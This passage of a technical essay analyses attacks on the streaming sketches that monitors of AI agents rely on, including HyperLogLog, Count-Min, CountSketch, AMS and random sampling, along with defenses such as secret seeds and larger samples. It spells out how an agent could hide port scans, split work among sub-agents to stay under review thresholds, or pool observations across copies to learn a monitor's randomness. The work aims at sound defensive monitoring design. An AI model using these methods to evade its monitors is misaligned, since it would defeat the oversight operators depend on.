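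A request raises the estimate if the site's sign pushes $Z$ away from zero. The agent therefore stays with a site while its requests pull $Z$ back toward zero, and switches when they push it away. Unless all ten sites have the same sign, which has probability 1/512, $Z$ stays within 10 of zero, so the estimate never exceeds 100. The true $F_2$ is at least $10 \times 1{,}000^2$, or 10 million, which is its value when each site gets 1,000 requests.

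The estimate is also wrong on average. It reaches 100 million in the rare case where all the signs agree, but its average over every possible choice of signs is less than 200,000. A sketch that averages 1,600 counters would work if the agent could choose among only ten sites, but an agent that can choose among many thousands of hosts has more ways to distort the estimate, whether it means to or not.

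The same feedback arises in ordinary software, even when nobody is trying to fool anyone. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app. The app uses data from some drivers to estimate the traffic on each road, then sends its users down the emptier roads, which changes the traffic it was measuring.

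### What enforcement reveals

An agent can often see what a monitor does, so it isn't necessarily oblivious even if the monitor keeps its estimates private.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) describes several cases of this. In one, a ship uses a radar based on a sketch to avoid a missile, and the attacker watches which way the ship turns. In another, a trader places orders based on sketches of the stock market, and a competitor watches the orders. Neither opponent sees an estimate.

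In their main result, the sketch answers only 0 or 1, according to whether the length of the input vector is small or large. For any linear sketch much smaller than the data, an adversary can use these answers alone to find inputs on which the sketch will often be wrong. The number of questions the adversary needs grows only polynomially with the number of rows in the sketch. However, the attack assumes that the adversary can submit any vector, which an agent that can only add events cannot do.

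None of these papers tests AI agents, so the rest of this argument is inference. If a monitor blocks an agent whenever an estimate crosses a threshold, the agent learns from each request whether the estimate has crossed it. A delay that grows with the estimate reveals more. A silent review reveals nothing until a reviewer stops the agent or asks it a question. The signal will be noisy because a busy network can also slow requests, so an agent might need many attempts to tell what caused a delay.

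Several copies of one model could gather these observations faster than a single agent. If 1,000 copies each experience ten decisions and record them in a shared file, each copy can draw on 10,000 observations. This helps only if the decisions depend on the same random choices. If monitors used separate hash functions, the copies would have to learn about each monitor separately. Pooling would therefore work best against a merged sketch of the whole fleet, which uses one set of hash functions.

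Many copies of an agent could also share the work of Hardt and Woodruff's attack, if they had the freedom it requires. The attack's questions fall into at most $r$ batches for a sketch with $r$ rows. Questions within a batch don't depend on each other's answers, so the copies could ask them at the same time.

Copies may not need to communicate. Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks, and a monitor that uses the same hash functions throughout interrupts some of the training runs. Uninterrupted runs will tend to earn more reward, so over many runs the model's habits could come to depend on the hash functions, even if no single run contained enough information to learn anything about them. The strength of this effect is an open question.

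### The bisection attack on a random sample

The simplest complete attack is on random sampling. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev consider a sampler that receives a stream of numeric events and keeps each one with a fixed probability $p$. In an honest stream, the events might be file sizes whose median the monitor wants to estimate.

The adversary keeps track of a range and always sends the number in the middle. If the sampler keeps the number, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range. Otherwise it moves to the lower half. The original version uses fractions between 0 and 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow. Here are six rounds that start with the range from 0 to 64:

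| Round | Range | Number sent | Kept? | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 64 | 32 | No | 0 to 32 |
| 2 | 0 to 32 | 16 | Yes | 16 to 32 |
| 3 | 16 to 32 | 24 | No | 16 to 24 |
| 4 | 16 to 24 | 20 | No | 16 to 20 |
| 5 | 16 to 20 | 18 | Yes | 18 to 20 |
| 6 | 18 to 20 | 19 | No | 18 to 19 |

The sampler has kept 16 and 18, the two smallest numbers in the stream, and rejected 19, 20, 24 and 32.

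This happens whatever the sampler's coin flips are. At every point, all the kept numbers are at or below the bottom of the range, and all the rejected ones are at or above the top. The next number is strictly inside the range. It becomes the new bottom if the sampler keeps it and the new top if not, so every kept number remains smaller than every rejected one. If the sampler keeps a tenth of a long stream, the sample's median will be near the stream's 5th percentile instead of the 50th.

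Reservoir sampling does only slightly better. It sometimes discards a number it accepted earlier, so the final sample isn't exactly the smallest $k$ numbers, but it contains only numbers that the sampler accepted at some point. With 1,000 places and a million events, the sampler accepts about 7,900 numbers on average over the whole stream, so the whole sample would come from roughly the smallest 0.8% of the stream.

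The attack needs two things. First, the adversary must learn whether the sampler kept each number before sending the next. A monitor that holds every sampled action for review reveals this immediately, while one that copies the action silently and reviews it the next day does not. If nothing the agent sees depends on the sampling, the agent is oblivious to the sample and the ordinary guarantee applies.

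Second, the adversary needs very many numbers to choose from. In the table, it runs out after six rounds because there is no whole number between 18 and 19. Halving a range for $n$ rounds takes about $2^n$ possible values, so file sizes of up to a billion bytes would last only about 30 rounds.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a version that needs shorter numbers because it divides the range unevenly. If the sampler keeps one event in 1,000, the adversary sends a number very near the top of the range, so each of the many rejections removes only 0.1% of the range. A million rounds then take numbers of roughly 11,400 bits each instead of a million bits. A file size has far fewer bits than that, although a long text could hold such a number.

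### Repairing the sample by making it larger

Since the attack depends on having so many possible values, a sampler can defend itself by keeping a sample that is large enough for the number of values there are. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the collection of sets whose shares the sample should reproduce to within $\varepsilon$. For the median and other percentiles of file sizes, there is one set for each size $b$, containing all the sizes up to $b$. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that reservoir sampling achieves this at the end of the stream, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against any adaptive adversary, if the number of places is

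$$k \ge \frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof starts with a single set, such as all files up to one megabyte. Suppose the sampler keeps each event with probability 0.1, and we count each kept event as ten. The error is our count minus the true count. Each time the adversary sends a file in the set, the error rises by 9 with probability 0.1 and falls by 1 with probability 0.9, so the average change is zero, whatever has happened before. A process like this is called a martingale, and it rarely drifts far. The adversary can decide when to send a file in the set, but it can't change the probability that the sampler keeps it.

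For reservoir sampling, a similar argument shows that the error on any one set exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 k/2}$. The probability that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ on at least one set is at most $|\mathcal{R}|$ times this bound, and requiring that product to be at most $\delta$ gives the formula. The bisection attack gets around the single-set argument because its bad set, which contains all numbers up to the largest one in the sample, depends on the coin flips and so can't be named in advance.

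For an oblivious adversary, the required size has the same form, but with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{R}$ replacing $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ and a different constant. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of items that the sets in $\mathcal{R}$ can divide in every possible way. For file sizes it is 1, because no set of the form "all sizes up to $b$" contains the larger of two files without the smaller.

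For file sizes of up to a billion bytes, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ is 20.7 and the adaptive guarantee requires a sample of about 20,800 events. With the same constant, the oblivious guarantee would require about 5,000. At 8 bytes per event, the adaptive sample still takes only 167 kilobytes, however long the stream is.

A monitor that acts throughout the stream needs the sample to be representative at every step. For reservoir sampling, this changes the constant and adds only $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\ln\ln n$ to the numerator, where $n$ is now the number of events. Even for a billion events, $\ln\ln n$ is about 3. The simpler sampler that flips a separate coin for each event can't meet this standard, because it will probably reject the first event, leaving the sample empty.

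Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues later replaced $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ with the Littlestone dimension, which is never much larger and is sometimes far smaller. Roughly, it is the number of rounds in which an adversary can name an item and declare it either in or out of a hidden set, with both answers still fitting some set in $\mathcal{R}$. For a billion file sizes, this is about 30, the number of times the range can be halved. But if the monitor only has to estimate each host's share of the contacts, the dimension is 1 however many hosts there are, because declaring one host "in" identifies the hidden set. A sample for finding the busiest hosts therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of hosts.

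Woodruff and Zhou observe that the sampling game is a white-box game, since the adversary sees the entire sample. Sampling can still work because it uses new randomness after the adversary chooses each event. A sketch such as AMS draws its random signs once and reuses them for the whole stream, so anything an adversary learns about them stays useful.

### Accurate counts of harmful activity

Robustness limits the error in estimating a statistic, but even the true value may not indicate harm. If an agent steals a private key and sends it to one outside host, its count of distinct hosts is 1. A robust sketch will correctly estimate about 1, as it would for an agent that contacted one harmless host.

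An agent can also adapt by changing its behavior, without causing any error in the sketch. In Woodruff and Zhou's network example, the attacker responds to rate limits by spreading its traffic over more connections. The traffic on each connection falls, so an exact counter would also miss the attack.

Suppose a monitor reviews every agent that makes more than 5,000 tool calls, and an agent divides a job of 20,000 calls equally among five sub-agents. Each sub-agent makes 4,000 calls, so the monitor reviews none of them, even though its counts are correct. To detect the job, the monitor would have to count calls per task or add up the calls of all the sub-agents that one agent created.

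## Attacks on distinct counts

If a monitor's distinct count is far too low, an agent that scans 50,000 hosts can look like one that contacts a few hundred. If the count is too high, a harmless agent looks like a scanner, and enough false alarms will use up the reviewers' time. *CARBINE* (Ding, 2024) describes the same two threats to networks that use HyperLogLog to detect denial-of-service attacks and port scans.

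### Keeping the registers low

Paterson and Raynal (2021) showed in *HyperLogLog: Exponentially Bad in Adversarial Settings* that an attacker can make the algorithm's estimate exponentially smaller than the true count if they know its internals and have some choice over which items the sketch records.

The attack is possible because half of all items have a hash whose first 1 is in position 1, and these items can't change a register that already holds 1 or more. An attacker who can compute the hash function only has to use such items. Reviriego and Ting (2020), in *Security of HyperLogLog (HLL) Cardinality Estimation*, give the example of a monitor that counts network connections, where each item combines the addresses, the ports and the protocol. The attacker tries different source ports until the first 1 in the hash is in position 1, which takes two attempts on average. Changing the source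 port doesn't change the connection's destination.

Paterson and Raynal tested their attack on the database Redis, whose HyperLogLog has 16,384 registers. According to the notes to their attack code, the program can first insert about 159,000 honest items, enough for nearly every register to hold at least 1. Half of all possible items will then leave the sketch practically unchanged. The program can also insert about 318,000 honest items, which brings nearly every register to at least 2 and the share to three quarters, or about 636,000, which brings them to at least 3 and seven eighths. If the attacker adds a million items that leave the sketch practically unchanged to the one holding 159,000, the true count rises to 1,159,000 but the estimate stays near 159,000, as it would even after a billion.

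If the sketch is empty, the attacker needs a different set of items, ones that share registers, because HyperLogLog estimates small counts from the number of registers still at zero. In a sketch with 2,048 registers, one item in 128 falls into a given group of 16. If an agent contacted 1,000 hosts that all fall into that group, the sketch would estimate about 16, but the agent would need around 128,000 hosts to choose from. Whether it has that much choice depends on what the monitor counts. An agent can reword a request in thousands of ways, but it can't replace a particular host that it needs.

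Paterson and Raynal found that Ertl's newer version of HyperLogLog, which Redis uses, was also vulnerable. A better formula can't solve the problem, since any formula has to work from the registers, which the attacker's items leave unchanged. Markelon explains in *On the Security of Data Structures* that replacing the public hash function with a secretly keyed one does work.

Redis's developers were not persuaded they should worry about this kind of attack. In 2024, *Probabilistic Data Structures in the Wild*, by Filić, Hofmann and colleagues, reported attacks on Redis's other summaries. The developers disputed that it made sense to analyse these summaries in adversarial settings, but agreed to consider random seeds for the hash functions.

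### Attacking with a copy of the monitor

Reviriego and Ting also tried an attack that doesn't require knowing the hash function. The attacker runs a copy of the same software, inserts items one at a time, and checks the estimate after each one. Items that don't raise the estimate probably have low hash values, so the attacker keeps them.

They started with 250,000 distinct items in Redis and ran this filter three times, each time on the items left from the previous round. This left 74,390 items, whose count Redis estimated as 15,780, just over a fifth of the true number.

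Markelon reports that Paterson and Raynal consider this setting unrealistic, though they also improved the attack. The objection seems right for open-source software. If the hash function is fixed, the attacker can read it in the code and doesn't need to experiment. If each installation draws its own secret seed, the attacker's copy will have a different seed, and the real monitor will count items that the copy misses. The attack matters mainly for closed products that use the same hash function in every unit.

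### Inflating the estimate

An attacker who wants to raise the estimate needs items with unusually high hash values. The harmonic mean limits the influence of any single register, so one or two such items are not enough. If all the registers hold the same number and the attacker raises half of them to the maximum, the estimate roughly doubles. A tenfold increase requires raising 90% of the registers, and a hundredfold increase requires 99%.

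An attacker therefore needs about one item per register. Reviriego, Adell and Ting (2020), in *HyperLogLog (HLL) Security*, showed that this many items can produce any estimate the attacker likes, and that an attacker can find them without knowing the hash function. Suppose 100,000 items have gone into a sketch with 4,096 registers. Each register holds a number that came from a single item, so about 4,096 of the items determine the whole sketch, and the other 96,000 could be left out. The attacker again uses a copy of the software to find the ones that matter:

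1. Insert all 100,000 items and keep each one that raises the estimate.
2. Put the kept items into a new sketch, insert all 100,000 again, and add any that raise the estimate this time. This recovers items whose effect didn't show in the first pass, for instance because the software rounds its answers.
3. Insert the kept items into an empty sketch in reverse order, and again keep only those that raise the estimate. An item that arrived late had to beat the earlier ones in its register, so the highest item now tends to come first and the rest drop out.

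Reviriego and colleagues ran this on Presto, a data-processing system whose HyperLogLog has 4,096 registers by default:

| Count to imitate | Items the attacker inserts | Presto's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4,088 | 19,739 |
| 40,000 | 4,124 | 39,625 |
| 60,000 | 4,125 | 59,132 |
| 80,000 | 4,127 | 79,314 |
| 100,000 | 4,134 | 98,723 |

The attack on Redis gave similar results, with close to 16,384 items. Preparing the attack takes about as much computation as inserting the number of items the attacker wants to fake, which is little for any count likely to come up in practice.

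An inflated count in a merged sketch can also hide a real scan. Merging keeps the larger number in each register, so one agent with a few thousand well-chosen contacts can fill the fleet's sketch with high values that never decrease. If the registers already correspond to ten million hosts, a scan of 100,000 new hosts will raise the estimate by about 1%, which is within the normal error.

### Detecting manipulated registers

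To detect these attacks, Reviriego and Ting propose keeping two sketches of the same stream, one with the shared hash function, which allows merging, and one with a secret random seed. Items chosen to distort the first sketch's estimate affect the second as ordinary items would, so an attack makes the two estimates diverge. With 1,024 registers in each sketch, the estimates should normally differ by about 4.6%, so a monitor could raise an alarm when they differ by five times that, or 23%.

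Ding tried the two-sketch test, with a lower threshold of 9%, on recorded internet traffic mixed with real denial-of-service attacks. The results depended heavily on what the sketch counted. When it counted pairs of addresses, the attacks added only 1% to 5% to the number of distinct items, and the test detected them in 2.5% to 37% of the time intervals. The test misses attacks that barely change the count, but in these cases the hidden items could distort the total by only a few percent. Missing them is a bigger problem for a fleet-wide sketch than for one that covers a single agent, where the hidden contacts would make up much of the total.

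Ding's own system adds a check on the packets themselves. About half of them should have hash values whose first 1 is in position 1, and an attack that relies on such packets raises that share. In one traffic recording, the check caught 95% of attacks that added 10% to the traffic, but only 31% of those that added 5%. Ding concedes that the check would be nearly useless against an attacker whose packets had a normal mix of hash values.

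### Learning from the answers alone

The attacks described so far rely on a public hash function or a copy of the monitor. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ahmadian and Cohen, 2024) showed that ordinary answers from the real system can be enough for an attack, even if the hash function is secret.

They consider a system that sketches many sets with the same hash function, which is necessary for merging the sketches. Each query is one of these sets, and the answer is its estimated size. In a fleet of agents, for example, each set could be the hosts that one agent contacted in one hour.

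What the answers reveal is easiest to see in the bottom-$k$ sketch, a simpler relative of HyperLogLog. It hashes every item to a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the $k$ smallest numbers. If the largest number it keeps is $T$, the estimate is $(k-1)/T$. With 1,000 items and $k = 100$, $T$ will be around 0.1 and the estimate around 990.

Suppose host A has a very small hash value. Whenever A is in a set, it takes up one of the $k$ places, which lowers $T$ slightly and raises the estimate by a fraction of about $1/k$. A host with a large hash value doesn't change the estimate. So sets that include A get slightly higher estimates on average than sets that don't, and anyone who sees enough estimates can identify A as influential.

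Ahmadian and Cohen's attack does exactly this:

1. Fix a collection of items, and form many random sets by including each item with probability ½.
2. Obtain the estimate for every set.
3. For each item, average the inverses of the estimates over all the sets that contained it.
4. Sort the items by this average. Influential items tend to come first, because their sets had higher estimates.

A set taken from the front of the list contains too many influential items, so the sketch overestimates its size. The sketch underestimates the size of a set taken from the back, which contains too few.

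One influential item shifts the estimate by about $1/k$, while the other items in the random set move it up and down by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the noise is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as the shift. Averaging over $q$ queries divides the noise by $\sqrt{q}$, so it takes about $k$ queries to bring the noise down to the size of the shift. For $k = 416$, the shift is 0.24% and the noise is 4.9%. After $4k = 1{,}664$ queries, each item has been in about 832 sets, and the noise in its average is down to 0.17%.

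In experiments with HLL++, the most widely used version of HyperLogLog, $4k$ queries were enough to produce sets whose size the sketch overestimated or underestimated by 40%. Cohen and Ahmadian's slides show results for $k = 104$ and $k = 416$, where the normal errors would be about 10% and 5%. An attacker who knows the hash function can cause much larger errors, but a 40% underestimate would still let an agent reach about 1,670 hosts before being flagged by a monitor set to flag agents at 1,000. More queries can produce larger errors. For the bottom-$k$ sketch, Ahmadian and Cohen prove that on the order of $k/a^2$ queries will find a subset that contains a fraction $a$ of the items but has an estimated size comparable to that of the whole collection.

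The attacker chooses the sets without using earlier answers, and uses the answers only for the final sorting. Somebody could therefore run the same calculation on records of normal activity, provided that most items appear in enough sets. The attack could also happen by accident, for example through the optimisation processes Ahmadian and Cohen mention, which favour items from sets with high or low estimates.

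### The quadratic limit

A monitor can reveal less than its best estimate by rounding the number, or by acting only when the number is clearly too large. Ahmadian and Cohen therefore consider an attacker who gets a single bit per query. The bit must be 0 if the set has fewer than $A$ items and 1 if it has more than $2A$, and in between either answer is acceptable. The responder may use any method, and may even know the attack and all earlier queries.

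The attacker again asks about random sets, this time of varying density, and gives a point to each item in the set whenever the answer is 1. Influential items make a set look larger, so they collect more points on average. Once an item's score is clearly above the median, the attacker moves it to a group called the mask and adds the mask to every later query. As the mask fills with influential items, it determines the contents of the sketch. Eventually, a small set and a large one produce nearly the same sketch when combined with the mask, so no method can tell them apart.

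The answering party could mislead the attacker with deliberately wrong answers, but the attacker's goal is to get wrong answers. The attack takes about $k^2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, against the standard types of mergeable distinct-count sketch.

*One Attack to Rule Them All* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) extended this to much broader classes of sketches. About $k^2$ queries defeat any linear sketch for distinct counts (the kind that can handle deletions) over the real numbers or a finite field of prime order. About $k^2$ queries also defeat any mergeable sketch that is monotone, which roughly means that it retains at least as much information about a set as about any of its subsets. For mergeable sketches in general, the paper's bound is $k^4$ queries.

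The proof uses the fact that a small sketch can depend on only a few items at a time. It starts with a smallest group of items that has the same sketch as the whole collection. If the sketch has $k$ bits, this group has at most $k$ items. Removing the group and repeating the step on the remaining items, for a few rounds if the sketch is monotone or about $k$ rounds otherwise, produces a pool of removed items. This pool almost always determines the sketch of a random query, so items outside it hardly matter. The number of queries the attack needs is roughly the square of the pool's size, which gives $k^2$ for monotone sketches and $k^4$ for others.

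For monotone and linear sketches, about $k^2$ adaptive queries is also the most that a defender can hope to withstand. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues note that a system can withstand about that many by keeping $k$ independent copies of a sketch and picking one at random to answer each query.

With $k = 2{,}048$, $k^2$ is about 4.2 million. A monitor that acts once a minute on separate estimates for 10,000 agents gives 14.4 million answers a day, so it would pass that number in about seven hours. This comparison is rough because the bounds leave out constants and logarithms. The attacker also needs enough control to choose the sets, see an answer for each, and keep using the same items with the same hash function.

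The limit doesn't apply to a single count that can only grow. If a monitor keeps one running total of hosts contacted, the attacker can't go back to a smaller set and try again. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues point out that making such a count robust takes only a logarithmic increase in size.

### Limiting how often each item takes part

In the attacks above, most items appear in a large share of the queries. Cohen and Ahmadian asked at the end of their slides whether a sketch could be robust if items appeared in only a limited number of queries. Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025) proved that it can in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*.

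One defense uses the bottom-$k$ sketch with a new way of computing the estimate. With high probability, every answer is within a relative error of $\alpha$ if no item takes part in more than $r$ queries, where $r$ is on the order of $k^2\alpha^4$ up to logarithmic factors. An item takes part in a query if it is in the queried set and its hash value is low enough to enter that set's sketch. The total number of queries can be exponential in $k$.

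The limit should apply to items rather than queries because the attacker is trying to learn the items' hash values, which are independent of each other, so a query that leaves out an item reveals nothing about that item's hash value. Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer treat the hash values as private data and add noise to the counts taken from the sketch. Each answer then leaks a little about the items that contributed to it, and the proof adds up the leaks for each item separately. In simulations, this analysis gave gains of 12 to 100 times over counting every query.

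The factor $\alpha^4$ makes the condition stricter than it first appears. With $k = 2{,}048$ and a 10% error ($\alpha = 0.1$), $k^2\alpha^4$ is only about 420. Using ten times as many entries would raise this to about 42,000.

We can only estimate whether the traffic of AI agents would stay within such a limit, because Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer simulated their queries and didn't test agents. Sets with fewer than $k$ items are no concern, since the sketch holds all of their hash values and the monitor can count them. The limit matters for very busy agents and for merged sketches. Suppose a company has 1,000 teams of agents, and its monitor estimates once an hour how many hosts each team has contacted in that hour. A host that three teams contact every hour would take part in at most 72 queries a day, so the monitor could go nearly six days before it needed a new hash function. But almost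 every team will contact the same few code repositories and package servers, and any of these with a low hash value would exceed 420 queries within the first hour.

A second version of the estimator handles popular items like these. It counts how often each item has taken part and stops using an item once its count reaches the limit. The estimates remain accurate as long as retired items make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of a sketch's entries. If a team contacts 5,000 hosts and 100 of them are popular, only about 2% of its sketch will be retired, well below 10%. Honest traffic could therefore meet the condition in the cases that matter most for a distinct count, where an agent or team contacts many hosts that few others use.

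If the monitor queries every minute for the number of hosts contacted since midnight, a host with a low hash value that appears early in the day can take part in every later query, more than 1,000 by midnight. Keeping a separate set for each hour avoids this.

A hostile agent can break the condition because it controls the traffic. A thousand copies of the agent could contact the same 5,000 hosts every hour until most of the entries had retired. However, the monitor keeps the counters, so it can measure what share of a sketch has retired and detect when the estimate is no longer reliable. The counters take up memory beyond the sketch, since the monitor needs one for every item that has ever entered an answer.

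## Attacks on frequency and norm estimates, and the limit of linear sketches

An attacker can also distort estimates of frequencies and of the second moment $F_2$. Some attacks exploit a detail of one particular sketch. The most general attack, from October 2026, needs about $k^2$ queries to defeat any fixed linear sketch that has $k$ rows and estimates $\sqrt{F_2}$, the norm of the frequency vector.

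### Inflating a count in Count-Min

A Count-Min estimate is the smallest of an item's counters, so an attacker can inflate a host's estimate only by raising the host's counter in every row. It can do this by contacting other hosts that share one or more of those counters, without contacting the host itself. With four rows, it needs at most four such hosts.

Suppose the table has 1,024 columns and 4 rows, and an agent contacts each of four colliding hosts 250,000 times. This raises each of the target's counters, and therefore its estimate, by 250,000. For a stream of a million events fixed in advance, the standard guarantee is that this table overestimates a count by at most about 2,650, with probability 98%. The attack produces an error 94 times that bound.

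If the hash function is public, finding the four hosts by trial and error takes about 8,533 hash evaluations on average. Filić and colleagues needed only 67 against Redis, because its Count-Min sketch uses a hash function that is easy to run backwards, so their program can start from a counter's position and compute an item that lands there. For a table with 4,096 columns and 8 rows, their method took 129 evaluations instead of about 89,000. The saving hardly matters, since an ordinary computer can do 89,000 evaluations in a fraction of a second.

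A secret hash function prevents this kind of search, but the estimates can still reveal collisions. If contacting host B raises the estimate for host A, the two must share a counter. Starting from an empty table of the size above, an attacker must contact about 2,100 random hosts on average to raise the estimate for A above zero. The host that raises it is one of those the attacker needs.

In 2019, Clayton and colleagues reached largely negative conclusions about the standard Count-Min sketch, but proved that variants with secret keys or salts (random values mixed into the hash) were secure in the settings they modelled. According to Filić and colleagues, later work by Markelon and colleagues showed that efficient attacks still caused massive errors when the hash functions had secret keys or the table's contents were private. Markelon's group also designed a variant called Count-Keeper, which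 makes the attacks less effective and can flag suspicious estimates.

In an insertion-only stream, none of these attacks can push an estimate below the true count. If an agent sends the same request 50,000 times, a Count-Min sketch will report an estimate of at least 50,000 for it, but the agent can make other requests look just as frequent if it chooses the items being counted. It can invent new request texts until some of them collide, but it can't search for collisions this way if the items are agent names that the operator assigned.

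An attacker can hide a frequent item from a structure that can underestimate counts. One example is Redis's Top-K, which lists the most frequent items. Each of its counters belongs to one item at a time. When a different item arrives at a counter with value $c$, the program lowers the counter by one with probability $0.9^c$, and the new item takes over only if the counter reaches zero. At $c = 206$, that probability is about one in 2.7 billion, so an attacker who claims a counter early can keep it.

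Filić and colleagues tested this on the words of *War and Peace*. They inserted colliding items 206 times each, then the whole novel, in which the most common word occurs 34,577 times. In all 100 trials, none of the 20 most common words appeared in the reported top 20. The attack works only if the attacker inserts its items first, which an agent could do if it is already running when a monitor starts a new table.

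### Making noise look like a heavy hitter in CountSketch

Collisions in CountSketch can make an estimate too low or too high. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022), by Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, showed that an attacker can learn in which direction they shift it. The attack needs a number of queries proportional to the number of rows when the monitor uses the usual method of taking the median over the rows. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (2022), by Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, later gave an attack that works however the monitor interprets the sketch, provided that its method is normally correct.

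A query here is a whole frequency vector, and the answer is a list of its heavy hitters. The monitor uses the same hash functions and signs for every query. The attacker picks a target host and proceeds as follows:

1. Make a random "tail", a vector with an entry of $+1$ or $-1$ for each of many other hosts.
2. Add some contacts with the target host, few enough that it is unclear whether the target should count as a heavy hitter.
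3. Submit the combined vector and note whether the monitor reports the target.
4. Repeat with new tails. Then add up all the tails for which the monitor reported the target, and subtract the others.

The final vector contains no contacts with the target, but its sketch looks like that of a vector in which the target is a heavy hitter.

This happens because each tail randomly shifts the target's estimate slightly up or down, and the monitor is more likely to report the target when the shift is upward. Subtracting a tail reverses its shift, so if the attacker gets every sign right, all the shifts in the final vector are upward.

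For example, suppose the sketch has 25 rows and one tail typically adds one unit of noise to each row. Averaged over the rows, a tail shifts the estimate by about 0.16 units. A hundred tails with the right signs shift it by 16 units, while the noise in a row grows only to 10, because random errors partly cancel. In general, the shift grows in proportion to the number of tails and the noise grows with the square root of that number, so the shift exceeds the noise once there are somewhat more tails than rows.

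A monitor could randomise its reports so that each one reveals little about the tail and the attacker needs more queries, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this defence has a limit. Their attacker randomly varies the number of contacts with the target, from so few that the monitor should not report the target to so many that it must. A correct monitor therefore has to report the target more often when there are more contacts. But more contacts with a downward shift can produce the same sketch as fewer contacts with an upward shift. The monitor can't distinguish these cases, so it also has to report the target slightly more often when the shift is upward.

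With $\ell$ rows, the correlation between the reports and the shifts is at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so the attack takes about $\ell^2$ queries. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* gives a noise-based defence that withstands about $\ell^2$ queries, so no attack that works against every estimator could use far fewer. If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, CountSketch can correctly answer a number of them that is exponential in $\ell$.

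The attack's tails contain negative entries, so an agent could submit them only in a turnstile stream. The tails must also involve more hosts than the sketch can record exactly. If a vector has few enough nonzero entries, the monitor can recover all of it from the sketch, leaving no noise for the attacker to exploit. An agent that can reach only a few dozen hosts therefore couldn't carry out this attack on a sketch with hundreds of columns and enough rows.

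### Counting without random choices

The Misra–Gries algorithm, published in 1982, finds heavy hitters without making any random choices that an attacker could learn. It keeps at most $c$ counters, each labelled with an item. For each event, the program does one of three things:

- If the item has a counter, add one to it.
- If the item has no counter and fewer than $c$ are in use, give it one that starts at 1.
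- Otherwise, subtract one from every counter and delete those that reach zero. The new item gets no counter.

A program with two counters reads the stream A, A, B, A, C, B, A, D. After four events, A has 3 and B has 1. When C arrives, both counters are in use, so A drops to 2 and B loses its counter. B then gets a new counter and A rises to 3. When D arrives, A drops back to 2 and B loses its counter again. The program reports 2 for A, whose true count is 4, and 0 for the others.

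Each subtraction cancels $c + 1$ events, namely one for each counter and the one that has just arrived. It can therefore happen at most $F_1/(c+1)$ times in a stream of $F_1$ events, and each time it lowers an item's estimate by at most one relative to the true count. The estimate $\hat f_i$ for item $i$ always satisfies

$$f_i - \frac{F_1}{c+1} \;\le\; \hat f_i \;\le\; f_i$$

In the example, the error can be at most $8/3$, so the largest possible whole-number error is 2. An attacker who knows the program's entire state can push the error up to the bound, but not past it. With 999 counters and a million events, the list must include every agent that makes more than 1,000 calls, but it may omit one that makes exactly 1,000. At 12 bytes for each item and its count, the summary takes about 12 kilobytes, compared with 54 for a Count-Min sketch with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

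However, Misra–Gries can't estimate the number of distinct items or $F_2$, and it can't handle deletions because it keeps no record of the items it has dropped. It also needs many counters to find items whose counts are large compared with $\sqrt{F_2}$ but small compared with the total. If an agent contacts one host 10,000 times and 100 million other hosts once each, Misra–Gries needs about 10,000 counters to guarantee that it lists the busy host, whereas CountSketch with 300 columns and a few rows can estimate that host's count to within about 1,000, with high probability. According to Cohen and colleagues, a lower bound rules out an efficient deterministic sketch for heavy hitters of this kind, so a small summary that finds them has to use randomness.

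### Learning the signs in an AMS sketch

The random choices in the AMS sketch are the signs it assigns to hosts. The basic form keeps a single counter, the sum of each host's frequency times its sign, and squares it to estimate $F_2$.

An agent that sees the estimates can work out which hosts have the same sign. Suppose the frequency of a host is the number of connections the agent has open to it. The agent opens one connection to host 1, which makes the counter $+1$ or $-1$ and the estimate 1. It then opens a connection to host 2. The estimate becomes 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ. The agent closes the second connection and tests the next host the same way.

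After testing about 1,000 hosts, the agent knows roughly 500 that have the same sign. It opens one connection to each of 500 such hosts and closes all others. The counter is then $+500$ or $-500$, so the estimate is 250,000, but the true $F_2$ is 500. The agent doesn't need to know whether the shared sign is plus or minus, because the estimate is the square of the counter.

It could also use the signs to hide activity. If it opens 5,000 connections to one host and 5,000 to a host with the opposite sign, the true $F_2$ is 50 million but the estimate is 0.

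If the frequencies can only grow, the hosts the agent tested remain in the count, but the attack still works. The agent contacts 1,000 hosts, notes whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, and contacts host 1 again whenever the estimate reaches zero. It then contacts every host with the same sign as host 1 once more. The true $F_2$ is usually a few thousand, but the estimate usually exceeds 200,000.

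With many counters, a single answer no longer reveals a sign, but it still gives evidence of whether two hosts' signs match in more than half of the counters. If a sketch averages the squares of 1,600 counters, as 10% accuracy requires, and the agent holds 50 connections to host 1, the estimate is exactly 2,500. A connection to another host raises it by 1 on average. The change is larger if the new host's signs match host 1's in more than half of the counters, and smaller (often negative) if they match in fewer than half.

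The agent tests 5,000 hosts separately and keeps the 2,500 or so that raised the estimate by less than 1. On average, each of these hosts has the opposite sign from host 1 in about 816 of the 1,600 rows, just over half. If the agent opens one connection to each of them and keeps its 50 connections to host 1, together they cancel host 1's contribution to the counters almost completely. The estimate stays near 2,500, while the true $F_2$ is 5,000.

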